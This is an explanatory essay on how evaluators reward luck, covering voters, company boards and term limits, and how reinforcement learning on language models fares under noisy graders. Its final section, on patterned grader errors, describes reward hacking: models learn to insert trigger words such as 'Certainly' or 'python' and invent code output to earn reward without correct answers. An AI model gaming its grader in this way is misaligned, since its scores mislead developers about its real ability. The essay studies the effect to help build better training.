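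The updating weight helps explain the difference. Partisans can start with very different estimates of a mayor's ability and still raise them equally after a good year, so divergence alone need not weaken his incentive to make an effort. Desensitisation lowers the updating weight, so good results are less likely to override party loyalty among voters who consider both loyalty and ability.

Little and colleagues also find that motivated reasoning always weakens the relationship between performance and vote shares, but that a weaker relationship doesn't prove that accountability has suffered. For example, if 40 percent of voters always vote for one party and 40 percent always vote for the other, even a great improvement in performance can move only a fifth of the votes. But those votes decide who wins, so the incumbent may have just as much reason to work for them. The same pattern can also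 arise without motivated reasoning, since Little and colleagues show that their model is equivalent to standard ones in which voters reason correctly but have different preferences or information.

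## What do elections, firms and laboratory experiments show?

Researchers need separate evidence to show that evaluators mistake luck for ability and that agents work less as a result. The best-known studies of elections and firms test whether voters and company boards reward agents after lucky events or punish them after unlucky ones. To learn about effort, researchers have to study how agents behave, for example by comparing politicians who can run again with politicians who can't.

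### Governors and the price of oil

To test whether an evaluator rewards luck, a researcher needs an event that changes results, is easy to measure and lies outside the agent's control. Changes in the world oil price work well for studying how voters judge American governors, because a rise helps the economies of oil-producing states whoever is in office. Wolfers (2002), in *Are Voters Rational?*, found that voters in those states tended to re-elect their governors when the price rose and to remove them when it fell.

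Voters did make some allowance for luck. Leigh and Wolfers (2002), in *Oil prices may make US voters swing*, looked at every governor's election since the Second World War and found no tendency to punish governors for a national downturn. Voters seem to compare their state with the country as a whole, but this comparison misleads them in states whose economies swing more than the nation's. If a state's growth usually falls by 3 points when national growth falls by 2, voters who subtract the national 2 points will blame the governor for the remaining point, which would have been lost under any governor. Wolfers found that voters in such states re-elected incumbents in national booms and dismissed them in national recessions.

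Similar results come from other countries. In *Attribution Error in Economic Voting*, Hayes, Imai and Shelton studied elections in many countries between 1990 and 2009. Voters tended to oust governments during recessions even when the recession had spread from trading partners, though the strength of this tendency varied with voters' experience and education. In *The Political Costs of Oil Price Shocks*, Arezki, Djankov and colleagues (2022) report that incumbents are less likely to win re-election when imported oil becomes more expensive.

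The findings are mixed. Ebeid and Rodden, in *Economic Geography and Economic Voting*, tested whether American voters discount the state economy where weather and commodity prices drive it. Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg (2018), in *Learning about Voter Rationality*, list that paper among the studies finding that outside shocks did not hurt incumbents.

Ashworth and colleagues also question what a positive result would prove, because a shock can give voters new information. Suppose two thirds of incumbents govern well, compared with half of challengers. Those who govern well prepare for storms, but voters can't tell which incumbents have prepared until a storm arrives. In calm years they re-elect every incumbent. After a hurricane, they can see who was badly prepared and re-elect only the good two thirds. A researcher would correctly find that hurricanes cut the re-election rate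 from 100 to 67 percent, although no voter blamed anyone for the weather. If only a third of incumbents governed well, voters would replace them all in calm years, and a hurricane would raise the re-election rate from zero to 33 percent.

In this theory, a shock leaves re-election rates unchanged only in the special case where it shifts results without changing how much they reveal about the incumbent. A researcher therefore needs to know how voters rated incumbents and challengers beforehand to judge whether the voters made a mistake. Part of the oil result might be explained without any mistake by voters. If a slump reveals more about a governor than a boom does, governors whom voters initially favoured would lose more often in slumps. If storm preparation takes work, the chance that a hurricane will expose neglect gives a governor a reason to prepare.

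### Sharks and football

Other researchers have looked for events from which voters should learn nothing about the government. The most famous case is from the summer of 1916, when sharks killed four people off New Jersey and emptied the beach resorts at the height of the season. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels estimated that President Woodrow Wilson, who ran for re-election that November, lost about 3 percentage points in the four shore counties. They attributed the loss to voters punishing him for the attacks.

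Fowler and Hall (2016), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, collected all 97 fatal shark attacks in the United States between 1872 and 2012. They estimated that an attack lowered the vote for the president's party in that county by half a percentage point on average, but could not distinguish this from no effect. Achen and Bartels (2018), in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, replied that a typical attack does little economic damage and nobody blames the president for it, whereas in 1916 there was both economic damage and blame for the president. This is a fair response to an average result, but it leaves the shark finding dependent on one election in one state.

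Another of Fowler and Hall's checks weakens the shark-attack finding more. They compared coastal and inland counties in nearly 600 state-level presidential election results with no shark attack. About 5 percent should have shown a statistically significant difference by chance, but 27 percent did. Achen and Bartels object that coastal voters differ from inland voters for familiar reasons, and that this doesn't show the sharks had no effect. But it does mean that something else could have shifted the Jersey Shore's vote in 1916, and the usual significance test can't rule that out.

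Achen and Bartels have broader evidence from droughts and floods across the twentieth century. According to the History News Network, they estimate that such weather turned 2.8 million voters against Al Gore in 2000. A later replication only partly confirmed the drought and flood findings.

College football comes closer to a pure test, since a defeat has no connection with government. In *Irrelevant events affect voters' evaluations of government performance*, Healy, Malhotra and Mo (2010) found that a win by the local team in the ten days before an election gave the incumbent an extra 1.61 percentage points of the vote. The effect was larger for teams with more devoted fans, and it also appeared when they used betting odds to isolate the surprising part of each result. In a survey during the 2009 college basketball tournament, unexpected results changed people's approval of the president.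 The results had less influence on people whom the researchers had made more aware of the reasons for their mood.

Anthony Fowler and Pablo Montagnes suspected that the apparent effect of college football games on elections was a fluke, and worked out what else should be true if it were real. The effect should be stronger where people care more about college football, in the team's home county, and where the incumbent is running, and professional football should have a similar effect. They recount in *Irrelevant Events like College Football Games Do Not Likely Influence Elections* (The Journal of Politics) that none of these predictions held.

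Malhotra and Mo then joined Matthew Graham and Gregory Huber to repeat the analysis with additional elections. The estimates became weaker but mostly kept the same sign, and the team concluded that the evidence broadly supported the original claim. Fowler and Montagnes objected that most of the data was old. In the elections after 2006, which the original study had not covered, most estimates had the opposite sign, and the data ruled out an effect as large as the original. The team's reply, *How Should We Think about Replicating Observational Studies?* (2023), concedes that the evidence is weaker than earlier research suggested. It maintains that the critics overstate their case and disputes their preference for the new data.

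The critics have the better argument on that last point. Suppose that 20 elections show an effect of 1.6 points through chance alone, and 10 new ones show −0.2. The average over all 30 is still 1.0 because it includes the first 20, so testing whether the first result was a fluke requires looking at the new elections alone.

Müller and Kneafsey (2021), in *Evidence for the irrelevance of irrelevant events*, matched about a century of Irish election results with sports results and found that matches didn't affect votes there either. In The Loop's *Sport and politics do mix, but match results don't swing elections*, they suggest that Irish voters may not need to rely on their mood because they have regular contact with their politicians. The evidence that voters reward luck is therefore much stronger for the economy than for shark attacks or football.

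### Chief executives who are paid for luck

Company boards have more information than voters and more time to study it, but they also seem to reward luck. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001), in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, studied the 51 largest American oil companies from 1977 to 1994. They found that when shareholders' wealth rose by 1 percent, the chief executive's pay rose by 0.38 percent. When they counted only the part of performance predicted by the price of crude oil, pay still rose by 0.35 percent for each 1 percent rise. If boards had subtracted the effect of the oil price, the second figure would have been zero.

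The luck figure is imprecise, and the data are compatible with anything from just above zero to about 0.7. But Bertrand and Mullainathan found the same pattern in 792 large corporations when they measured luck by exchange rates or average industry performance. The pattern has also persisted. *Are Energy Executives Rewarded For Luck?* covers 78 oil and gas companies over 24 years and finds that a 10 percent rise in the oil price goes with a 2 percent rise in executives' pay. Pay rises more when the price goes up than it falls when the price goes down. *As Luck Would Have It*, on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, adds that pay is nearly as sensitive to the oil price as to changes in a company's market value generally.

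Pay for luck can arise without any misjudgment, although Leigh and Wolfers attribute the behaviour of both voters and boards to the same psychological error. Bertrand and Mullainathan favour an explanation they call skimming, in which an executive who has filled the board with allies largely sets his own pay and worries mainly that shareholders will notice. Shareholders are less likely to notice in a good year, whatever the reason for it. Consistent with this, each additional large shareholder on the board reduced pay for luck by 23 to 33 percent.

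A careful board might also have good reasons to pay for luck. An oil executive's skills may be worth more to other employers when oil is expensive. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2000) suggest another reason in *Do CEOs Set Their Own Pay?*, an earlier version of the study, which is that rewarding an executive for anticipating an oil shock encourages him to keep watching for them. But if these were the only reasons, companies with strong shareholders should pay for luck as much as the others do.

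### Does a reward for luck weaken the reward for effort?

Suppose an oil executive earns $1 million, and his pay responds to performance as in Bertrand and Mullainathan's estimates. If he works harder and raises shareholders' wealth by 1 percent, he gains about $3,800. If a jump in the oil price raises their wealth by 20 percent, he gains about $70,000 without any extra work. A stricter board could take away the $70,000 by subtracting the effect of oil from his results, but he would still earn $3,800 for the 1 percent he added, so he would have the same reason to work.

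The model in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?* makes the point generally. In slightly simplified form,

pay = fixed salary + rate × (effort + visible luck + hidden luck).

Subtracting visible luck makes pay steadier but doesn't change the rate, which is what an extra unit of effort earns. If the luck is left in, shareholders have to pay a cautious executive for bearing the extra risk. Pay for luck doesn't reduce effort by itself, but effort could suffer if the board chose a lower rate to limit that risk. It could also suffer if the board set a floor under pay to protect executives from bad years, because below the floor slightly better performance would earn nothing.

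Elections are different because votes matter only if they change who wins. An irrelevant event that moves votes makes the result more random, so effort is usually a little less likely to decide it. The effect of football on votes is disputed, but even if it were real, it would barely change a governor's incentive to work. Suppose he expects exactly half the vote, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Work that wins him one more point then raises his chance of re-election by 7.9 percentage points. If football shifted the vote by as much as Healy and colleagues estimated, and the local team was equally likely to win or lose, the same work would raise his chance by 7.8 points.

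Nobody expected the shark attacks of 1916, so fear of losing votes over them can't have influenced how Wilson governed in 1915. Incumbents respond to what they expect voters to do, and a study of votes cast after a surprise doesn't measure that expectation.

Achen and Bartels nevertheless hold that voters who mistake luck for skill weaken elections as a means of "selecting and sanctioning" leaders. Their evidence bears on selection, since voters who punish bad luck will sometimes remove a good president, but it doesn't show that any president worked less. To show that, they would need to know how much a president's reward changes when the president's own part of the result improves, and how the president responds. Voters could react strongly to both oil prices and good government, or only to oil prices. In Glaeser and Ponzetto's theory, underrating luck can even raise effort.

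### What agents do when they can be rewarded

Term limits let us observe effort more directly, because a governor who can't run again no longer needs to impress voters. Timothy Besley and Anne Case used them in *Does Electoral Accountability Affect Economic Policy Choices?* (1995), a study of American governors from 1950 to 1986. When a term limit prevented a Democratic governor from running again, taxes and spending were higher and state incomes were lower. These governors may have made less effort, or they may have felt free to follow their own views on taxes.

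Selection and experience can also hide the effect of re-election incentives. In a state with a two-term limit, every governor who can't run again has already won re-election, so he is probably more able than the average newcomer and certainly more experienced. If losing the incentive lowered a state's growth by half a point, and better selection and experience raised it by half a point, a governor in his last term would do exactly as well as one in his first. A simple comparison would then suggest that re-election has no effect on behaviour.

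In *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* (2011), James Alt, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Shanna Rose separated the two by using differences in term limits between states. Some states had limited governors to one term, some had limited them to two, and others did not limit terms.

| | Can run again | Can't run again |
|---|---|---|
| First term | States without a one-term limit | States with a one-term limit |
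| Second term | States without a two-term limit | States with a two-term limit |

Governors in the same row have served equally long but have different incentives, so a difference between them points to effort. Governors in the same column have the same incentive, so a difference points to ability and experience. Alt and his co-authors found that economic growth was higher, and taxes, spending and the state's borrowing costs were lower, under governors who could run again than under those who couldn't. The same was true of re-elected governors compared with first-term ones. This second difference also explained why the effect of term limits had seemed to fade over the years. As states replaced one-term limits with two-term limits, more of the governors who couldn't run again had already been re-elected.

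States didn't choose their term limits at random, and one-term limits were most common in the South, so the comparison across a row may pick up other differences. Growth also measures work only indirectly. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan measured hidden behaviour more directly in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (2011). Brazil's federal government chose municipalities by lottery and audited their spending of federal money. Mayors who could still run for re-election misappropriated 27 percent fewer resources than mayors who couldn't.

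The difference was larger in municipalities where people had less access to information and where courts were less likely to punish corruption. Newspapers and judges also restrain mayors in their final term, so an election may add less where both are strong. This could explain why the difference was not smaller where voters were poorly informed, as one might expect if such voters provide a weaker incentive.

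These studies compare agents who have an evaluator to impress with agents who don't. They show that agents can make a real effort even when the evaluator is imperfect. For example, voters seem to reward American governors for oil prices, yet governors perform better when they can run again. The comparison can't show whether governors would do more or less for voters who understood the oil market. A closer test would measure whether the performance gap between governors who can and can't run again is smaller in oil states, where luck has more influence on the vote.

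### Effort in the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers can set the amount of luck and see what the evaluator believes. Alexander Koch, Albrecht Morgenstern and Philippe Raab built a version of Holmström's labour market for *Career Concerns Incentives* (2009). Participants playing workers did make an effort to look able, as the theory predicts, although people's mistakes became less frequent only with time. Employers' beliefs were on average consistent with workers' actual behaviour, but they paid somewhat too much for workers. This was a mild form of the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder tends to be whoever has overestimated the prize. The incentive therefore worked even though employers overpaid.

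Randolph Sloof and Mirjam van Praag varied the noise directly. In *Performance Measurement, Expectancy and Agency Theory* (2008), they paid participants according to their performance on a real task plus a random number. Making the random number more variable didn't change how hard people worked. In a later experiment, *The Effect of Noise in a Performance Measure on Work Motivation* (2010), participants worked harder when the noise was large. Neither result contradicts Holmström, because noise weakens career concerns through the evaluator's inference about ability, and nobody in these experiments had to infer anyone's ability. The experimenters had fixed the rate of pay in advance, so an extra unit of work earned the same amount however noisy the measure was.

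In a contest, as in an election, noise should usually weaken the incentive to exert effort. Josse Delfgaauw and colleagues ran elimination tournaments among the 208 stores of a retail chain for *The Effects of Prize Spread and Noise in Elimination Tournaments* (2015). Shifting prize money from the first round to the second slightly improved sales performance in the second round and slightly reduced it in the first. Stores with steady past performance responded significantly more than stores with erratic past performance. This fits the theory, but the researchers didn't assign the noise at random, and stores with erratic sales may differ in other ways.

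To separate the effect of misjudgement from that of noise, an experiment would have to keep the true amount of luck fixed, change only what the evaluators believe about it, and make sure the agents know those beliefs. It would also have to vary the reward, because in the theory underrating luck raises effort when pay depends on the evaluator's estimate of ability, but not when the evaluator only decides whether to keep or dismiss an agent who has a single task.

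## Does training survive a grader that errs at random?

Random mistakes by a grader, like luck in a mayor's results, raise the question of how much true performance the process still produces. Graders make mistakes even on problems with checkable answers. They may reject a correct answer (a false negative), as when the answer key has 0.5 and the checker rejects 1/2. They may also accept a wrong answer (a false positive), as when a test suite passes a program that fails on an untested case.

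Suppose a grader has a false-negative rate of 20 percent and a false-positive rate of 50 percent. It therefore accepts 80 percent of correct answers and 50 percent of wrong ones. The difference between these two rates is Youden's index:

J = share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted.

Here J is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. A perfect grader has a J of 1, and one that tosses a coin has a J of 0. If J is below zero, the grader accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones.

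*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) uses this index to work out whether random errors only slow training or also change its outcome. The paper studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which means training on checkable answers, and focuses on GRPO.

### What random errors do to an update

Suppose a model gets a problem right half the time, and the grader with a J of 0.3 scores 100 of its answers. It accepts 40 of the 50 correct answers and 25 of the 50 wrong ones. After GRPO subtracts the mean score and divides by the standard deviation, an accepted answer has an advantage of about +0.73 and a rejected one about −1.36. The average advantage is +0.31 for correct answers and −0.31 for wrong ones. With a perfect grader, the averages would be +1 and −1. The noisy grader still makes correct answers more likely, but at 31 percent of the speed of a perfect one.

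Rad and colleagues turn this into an equation for p, the share of the model's answers to a prompt that are wrong:

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)².

The left-hand side is how fast p changes during training. On the right, η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. J/σ is the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong answers, which is 0.63 in the example. The last term combines two effects, each of size p(1 − p). Training needs both correct and wrong answers to compare, and an update barely changes the probabilities of a model that is nearly certain of its answer. The term is therefore largest when the model is right half the time.

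Everything on the right except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above zero, the minus sign makes p fall towards zero. If J is zero, both kinds of answer have the same average advantage, and the updates have no consistent direction. If J is below zero, p rises until wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues compare the process to natural selection, in which types with above-average fitness become more common.

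Rad and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that training takes 1/J times as long as it would with a perfect grader, or 3.3 times as long in the example. The equation gives a somewhat longer delay because errors also change σ, so going from 10 percent correct to 90 percent takes about 3.9 times as long.

### The Python experiment

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, on 10,239 Python problems. They treated a test suite's verdicts as correct and flipped them at random, at rates they chose. Each run lasted 1,410 updates, and they repeated each setting five times. Before training, the model solved 12.8 percent of a separate set of problems on its first attempt.

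| J | False positives | False negatives | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

Accuracy moved in the direction the theory predicts in every row, but in the last row it fell further than predicted. A J of −0.1 should have lowered accuracy more slowly than a J of 0.3 raised it. Rad and colleagues suggest that a deteriorating model may write answers that exceed the length limit. The training software scores those answers as zero even when the reasoning was sound, which would lower J further.

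The two graders with a J of 0.3 also gave different results, and the equation explains why. When most answers are wrong, a grader with many false positives accepts many wrong answers along with the few correct ones. A grader that makes only false negatives accepts few answers, but all of them are correct. According to the equation, training at the model's starting accuracy is about 2.3 times as fast with the second grader. Once most answers are correct, training is faster with the first grader, because the second rejects many correct answers along with the few wrong ones.

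The experiment confirms that training can improve a model even when the grader rejects 70 percent of correct answers. It can't confirm that all graders with a positive J lead to the same final score, because the runs stopped while the scores were still far apart. Rad and colleagues take no position on this.

### Improvement from rewards that contain no information

The Python model learned almost nothing when J was zero, but an earlier study had reported large gains from random scores. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, and tested it on MATH-500, which contains 500 competition problems. It solved 49.4 percent before training. Correct grading raised this by 29.1 percentage points, and grading each answer by coin toss raised it by 21.4. Rewarding any answer that appeared in the required box, right or wrong, raised it by 13.8.

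The gains mostly came from a habit the model already had. In 65 percent of its answers, it wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, though it couldn't run the code. It was right 61 percent of the time when it did this and 28 percent when it didn't. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90 percent. Shao and colleagues got much of the same improvement without training by making the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python," which raised its score by 15 points. The same opening lowered the score of Meta's Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8 to 15.2 percent. Random rewards usually didn't help Llama models or the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models.

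Why random rewards would strengthen any habit is less clear, since their average effect should be zero. In a revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, GRPO's cap on how far one round of updates can move the model. If the cap is 20 percent, a word with a 50 percent probability can rise to 60 percent, while one with a 1 percent probability can rise only to 1.2 percent. Random increases and decreases then no longer cancel out, and the model drifts towards what it already tends to write. When they switched clipping off, the steady improvement disappeared, and runs got better or worse by chance.

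Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. They calculate that clipping provides no useful learning signal of its own. It makes the model more certain of its answers, which doesn't guarantee better answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* offers another explanation, which is that data contamination had exposed the model to the test problems before this training and random rewards help it recall them. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise describes the training as activating memorised shortcuts.

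Results on newer problems support the contamination explanation. On a 2025 competition set that postdates the models' training data, Shao and colleagues found that rewards other than correct grading changed scores by −0.4 to +4.5 points, while correct grading had a clear advantage. But Chen and colleagues found gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, another reasoning model, and they argue that contamination can't explain all of these gains. They also cite work by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards didn't reliably help and sometimes did harm.

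The cause remains unsettled, but Shao and colleagues themselves now say that such gains need not reflect "genuine capability improvements". In any study of noisy grading that uses Qwen models on mathematics, a model that gains 20 points from a noisy grader might therefore have gained as much from random rewards.

### Wrong answer keys

Shao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B entirely on wrong answer keys that the model itself had produced, and its score still rose by 24.1 points, only 5 points less than with correct keys. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked a sample of 20 of these supposedly wrong keys and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and some answers were correct but in an unexpected format. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro and manual checks to remove 16.4 percent of the data,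 then repeated the training on the remaining 12,769 problems.

The model scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 when trained with answer keys that were actually wrong than with correct ones, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on other competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in the box. Mixing wrong keys with correct ones also lowered the score, by 1.5 points when 10 percent were wrong and by more as the share grew. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers as keys, the model did worse than before training.

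Unlike a random flip, a wrong answer key causes the same error every time. If the key lists 12 and the right answer is 15, the grader always rejects 15 and accepts 12, so J on that question is negative however many answers the model writes. Keys taken from the model's own mistakes are especially harmful because the model is already inclined to give those answers. During training, the model earned 149 percent more reward on the wrong keys than on the correct ones, and it explored fewer alternatives.

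Such errors can still average out across questions. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, flipped the verdict on every answer to a randomly chosen 40 percent of questions. J was therefore −1 on those questions and 1 on the rest, for an average of 0.2. A useful habit, such as checking the arithmetic, would gain on 60 questions in 100 and lose on 40, for a net gain. Qwen-2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 rose from 5 percent to a peak of 72.0 percent, compared with 75.9 percent without flips. Training collapsed at 50 percent flips, where the average J is zero.

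The rise from 5 to 72 percent probably overstates what the model learned from the noisy verdicts. Using a different prompt, Shao and colleagues measured the same model at 41.6 percent before training, so some of the gain may come from learning to present answers as the checker requires. Lv and colleagues also trained the model without checking any answers, rewarding only phrases such as "first, I need to". Its score peaked at 70.2 percent, then fell as the model began reconsidering its work so often that it ran out of space to answer.

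A positive average J wasn't enough for every model. Llama-3.1-8B, which had done much worse than Qwen even with correct verdicts, fell to zero on MATH-500 when Lv and colleagues flipped 30 percent of them. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) suggests a reason. Its experiments replaced some correct keys with the model's most common wrong answer. In most settings, test scores stayed close to the clean result with up to 30 percent wrong keys, and Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70 percent. But Llama learned to match the wrong keys nearly as fast as the correct ones, which the paper takes as a sign of memorisation. Errors on separate questions can cancel only if the model learns something the questions have in common, rather than memorising each key, including the wrong ones.

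These results may conflict less with Zhu and Kang's than the titles suggest. A loss of a few points can count as "close" in one paper and as proof that no level of noise is safe in another. Zhu and Kang have the stronger case for real data because they also studied errors people had made naturally. They found mistakes in 372 of 600 questions from BIRD, a dataset for turning ordinary questions into database queries. Five models, the largest with 685 billion parameters, scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher after training on the corrected set than on the original.

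### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows how often a grader errs, the scores can be adjusted. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do this. Their backward correction changes the scores so that they are right on average. A standard formula for this is

corrected score = (score − false-positive rate) / J.

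With the grader from the first example, an accepted answer would score (1 − 0.5)/0.3 = 1.67 and a rejected one −1.67. Correct answers, which the grader accepts 80 percent of the time, would average 1, and wrong answers would average 0, just as with a perfect grader. Individual scores would still be erratic, so the model would need many of them. If the formula used the same error rates for every answer, applying it before GRPO's normalisation would have no effect, because the normalisation cancels any change that shifts and stretches all the scores in a group equally.

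The forward correction reweights the update instead and requires only the false-negative rate. To estimate that rate during training, Cai and colleagues have a small language model recheck answers the rule-based checker rejected. They report that both corrections beat uncorrected training across several models and mathematics benchmarks, and that the forward version learned faster and stayed stable under heavier noise. *Noise-corrected GRPO* takes a similar approach with estimated flip rates.

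Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on data with 50 percent wrong keys and supplied the true error rates, which a developer wouldn't normally have. Neither it nor four other modified training methods consistently beat ordinary GRPO, and all five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with correct keys. On the original BIRD data, models trained with the forward correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than those trained on corrected data.

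The two sets of results are compatible because Cai and colleagues assume that errors affect answers at random. A correction based on overall error rates can account for a checker that sometimes misses a correct answer, but it can't identify the questions whose answer keys are wrong. On those questions, training still pushes the model towards the wrong answer.

### When is training only slower?

Rad and colleagues' prediction that training will reach the same end result assumes that the errors are random, that training lasts long enough, and that the model gives some correct answers at the start. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that its results are consistent with their claim that noise mainly affects speed. Those results cover several kinds of noise and several model families, but only over limited training.

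*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, tested whether more computing could make up for a worse grader. The study trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, and added false positives and false negatives to the grading at controlled rates. Having the models write more answers per problem brought rapidly diminishing gains, and the accuracy gap caused by worse grading persisted.

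This counts against the idea that developers can make up for bad grading just by having the model write more answers per problem, but it doesn't directly test the equation, which doesn't include that number. Writing more answers makes each update less erratic, but the average speed still depends on J/σ, so the equation predicts a lasting gap unless the number of updates also grows. The study also found that false negatives did more damage than false positives, the opposite of the Python result, possibly because the models got more of these easier problems right. Under the equation, false negatives do more harm when more answers are right.

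Even with more updates, the final gains in accuracy can take very long. In the equation, the grader with a J of 0.3 needs about nine times as long as a perfect one to take a model from 90 to 99 percent correct. When only one answer in 100 is wrong, a perfect grader rejects only that answer, which gets an advantage of about −10. The noisy grader also rejects about 20 correct answers, and the wrong answer's average advantage is only −0.74. A developer who stops both runs after the same number of updates will therefore get a worse model from the noisy grader, even if both models would eventually have reached the same accuracy.

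Training doesn't help with a problem the model never solves, even if the grader is perfect. In that case p is exactly 1, and the equation gives no change because there is no correct answer to make more likely. If the model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, progress is possible in principle, but a group of eight answers will almost never contain a correct one.

The prediction also assumes that developers don't penalise the model for moving away from its original version. Rad and colleagues show that with such a penalty, training settles where the penalty offsets the grader's effect. A noisier grader has a weaker effect, so the model settles closer to its original version. Suppose half the model's answers are wrong at the start and the reward has ten times the weight of the penalty in their equation. The model ends with about 7 percent wrong answers under a perfect grader and 23 percent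 under the one with a J of 0.3, and longer training wouldn't close that gap.

The overall J can be positive even when the grader is worse than chance on some questions. If J is 0.9 on three quarters of the questions and −0.7 on the rest, the average is 0.5. A model that can tell the two groups apart could improve on the first while learning wrong answers on the second, so a positive average doesn't guarantee a good result when errors follow a pattern.

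## What happens when the grader's errors follow a pattern?

A model can learn to trigger a grader's errors if they follow a pattern, but not if they are random, because nothing it writes makes a random error more likely. If a grader accepts any answer containing a certain word, answers with that word earn more on average, and training makes the word more common whether or not the answers improve. Researchers call it reward hacking when the training score rises because of a flaw in the grader while true performance stalls or falls.

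Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error by planting both in an otherwise perfect grader.

### Errors planted in an arithmetic task

The models had to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these answers exactly, so Egashira and colleagues knew both the score each answer received and the score it should have received. They trained their two main models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, with a variant of GRPO. Each run had up to 500 updates, and each update used 64 problems with four answers per problem.

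Some graders made random errors. Others rejected correct answers that contained a common formatting mark, or accepted wrong answers that came close to the right number or contained a chosen word. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 500 new problems after training. Before training, Qwen scored 20.6 percent and OLMo 16.2 percent.

| Grader's error | Qwen | OLMo | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
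| None | 85.6 | 93.5 | Ideal |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 | Delayed |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 | Delayed |
| Rejects correct answers with the formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 | Delayed |
| Accepts answers within 10 percent of the right number | 69.2 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 | Collapse |

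In a delayed run, true performance lags behind the ideal run but ends at a similar level, although in one of these runs OLMo was still 13.5 points short when training stopped. In a plateau, true performance improves and then levels off too low, and in a collapse it eventually falls. The plateaus and collapses recurred when Egashira and colleagues repeated the runs with three random seeds, and again in shorter runs with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

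The gains before a plateau may also be smaller than they look. Sampling Qwen's words less randomly raised its score from 20.6 to 53.3 percent without any training, so some of the improvement to 64.3 percent may come from greater consistency rather than better arithmetic.

### Why wrong acceptances do more damage than wrong rejections

When a grader's only errors are false negatives, every answer it accepts is correct. A model can increase its reward by changing how it writes its answers, but it still has to get the sum right. The models trained with the formatting error first stopped using the mark and then learned arithmetic almost as well as usual.

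Even a grader that rejected every answer in English only slowed training. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that fooled the language-detection software. The arithmetic still improved, though few developers would want either habit. False negatives do more harm when the model can't avoid them by changing how it writes. If a grader rejects every answer in some subject, for example, the model learns nothing about that subject. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites one in which a rule-based checker's ordinary false negatives lowered the final score from 54.5 to 51.8.

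False positives let a model earn rewards without the right answer. The "Certainly" grader passes every answer that contains the word, but passes any other answer only if it is correct. At the start, about one in five is correct, so training favours the word. Once every answer contains it, all the scores are equal, so every advantage is zero and learning stops. The models mostly put "Certainly" in front of their usual working, so they kept the accuracy they had reached by then.

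"Python" spread in the same way, but the models also changed their method. They wrote Python-like code, which they couldn't run, and made up its output. One such answer to the sum above was −33.0534, while the right answer is 79.637. A similar habit had helped Qwen's mathematics model in the experiments with random rewards, so the harm depends on the model and the task.

Suppose three of the four answers to a problem contain "python" and the fourth is an ordinary attempt. If the ordinary attempt is correct, all four pass and every advantage is zero. If it is wrong, it is the only answer the grader rejects, and its advantage is −1.73. Its advantage can therefore be negative but never positive, so training makes ordinary attempts rarer.

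### Conditional advantage

Egashira and colleagues measure the difference between the two words with what they call conditional advantage:

conditional advantage of a trigger = average advantage, under a correct grader, of the answers that contain it.

In the earlier example of eight answers, a correct grader gave the two correct ones an advantage of +1.73 and the six wrong ones −0.58. If "Certainly" appears in one correct answer and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is +0.58. If "python" appears in two wrong answers, its conditional advantage is −0.58.

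To test the idea, they trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. All the phrases appeared in between 5 and 15 percent of the model's answers before training. The more frequent ones tended to cause a collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and a plateau if it was positive. Rarer phrases with a negative conditional advantage mostly faded away. Four examples show the pattern:

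| Trigger phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
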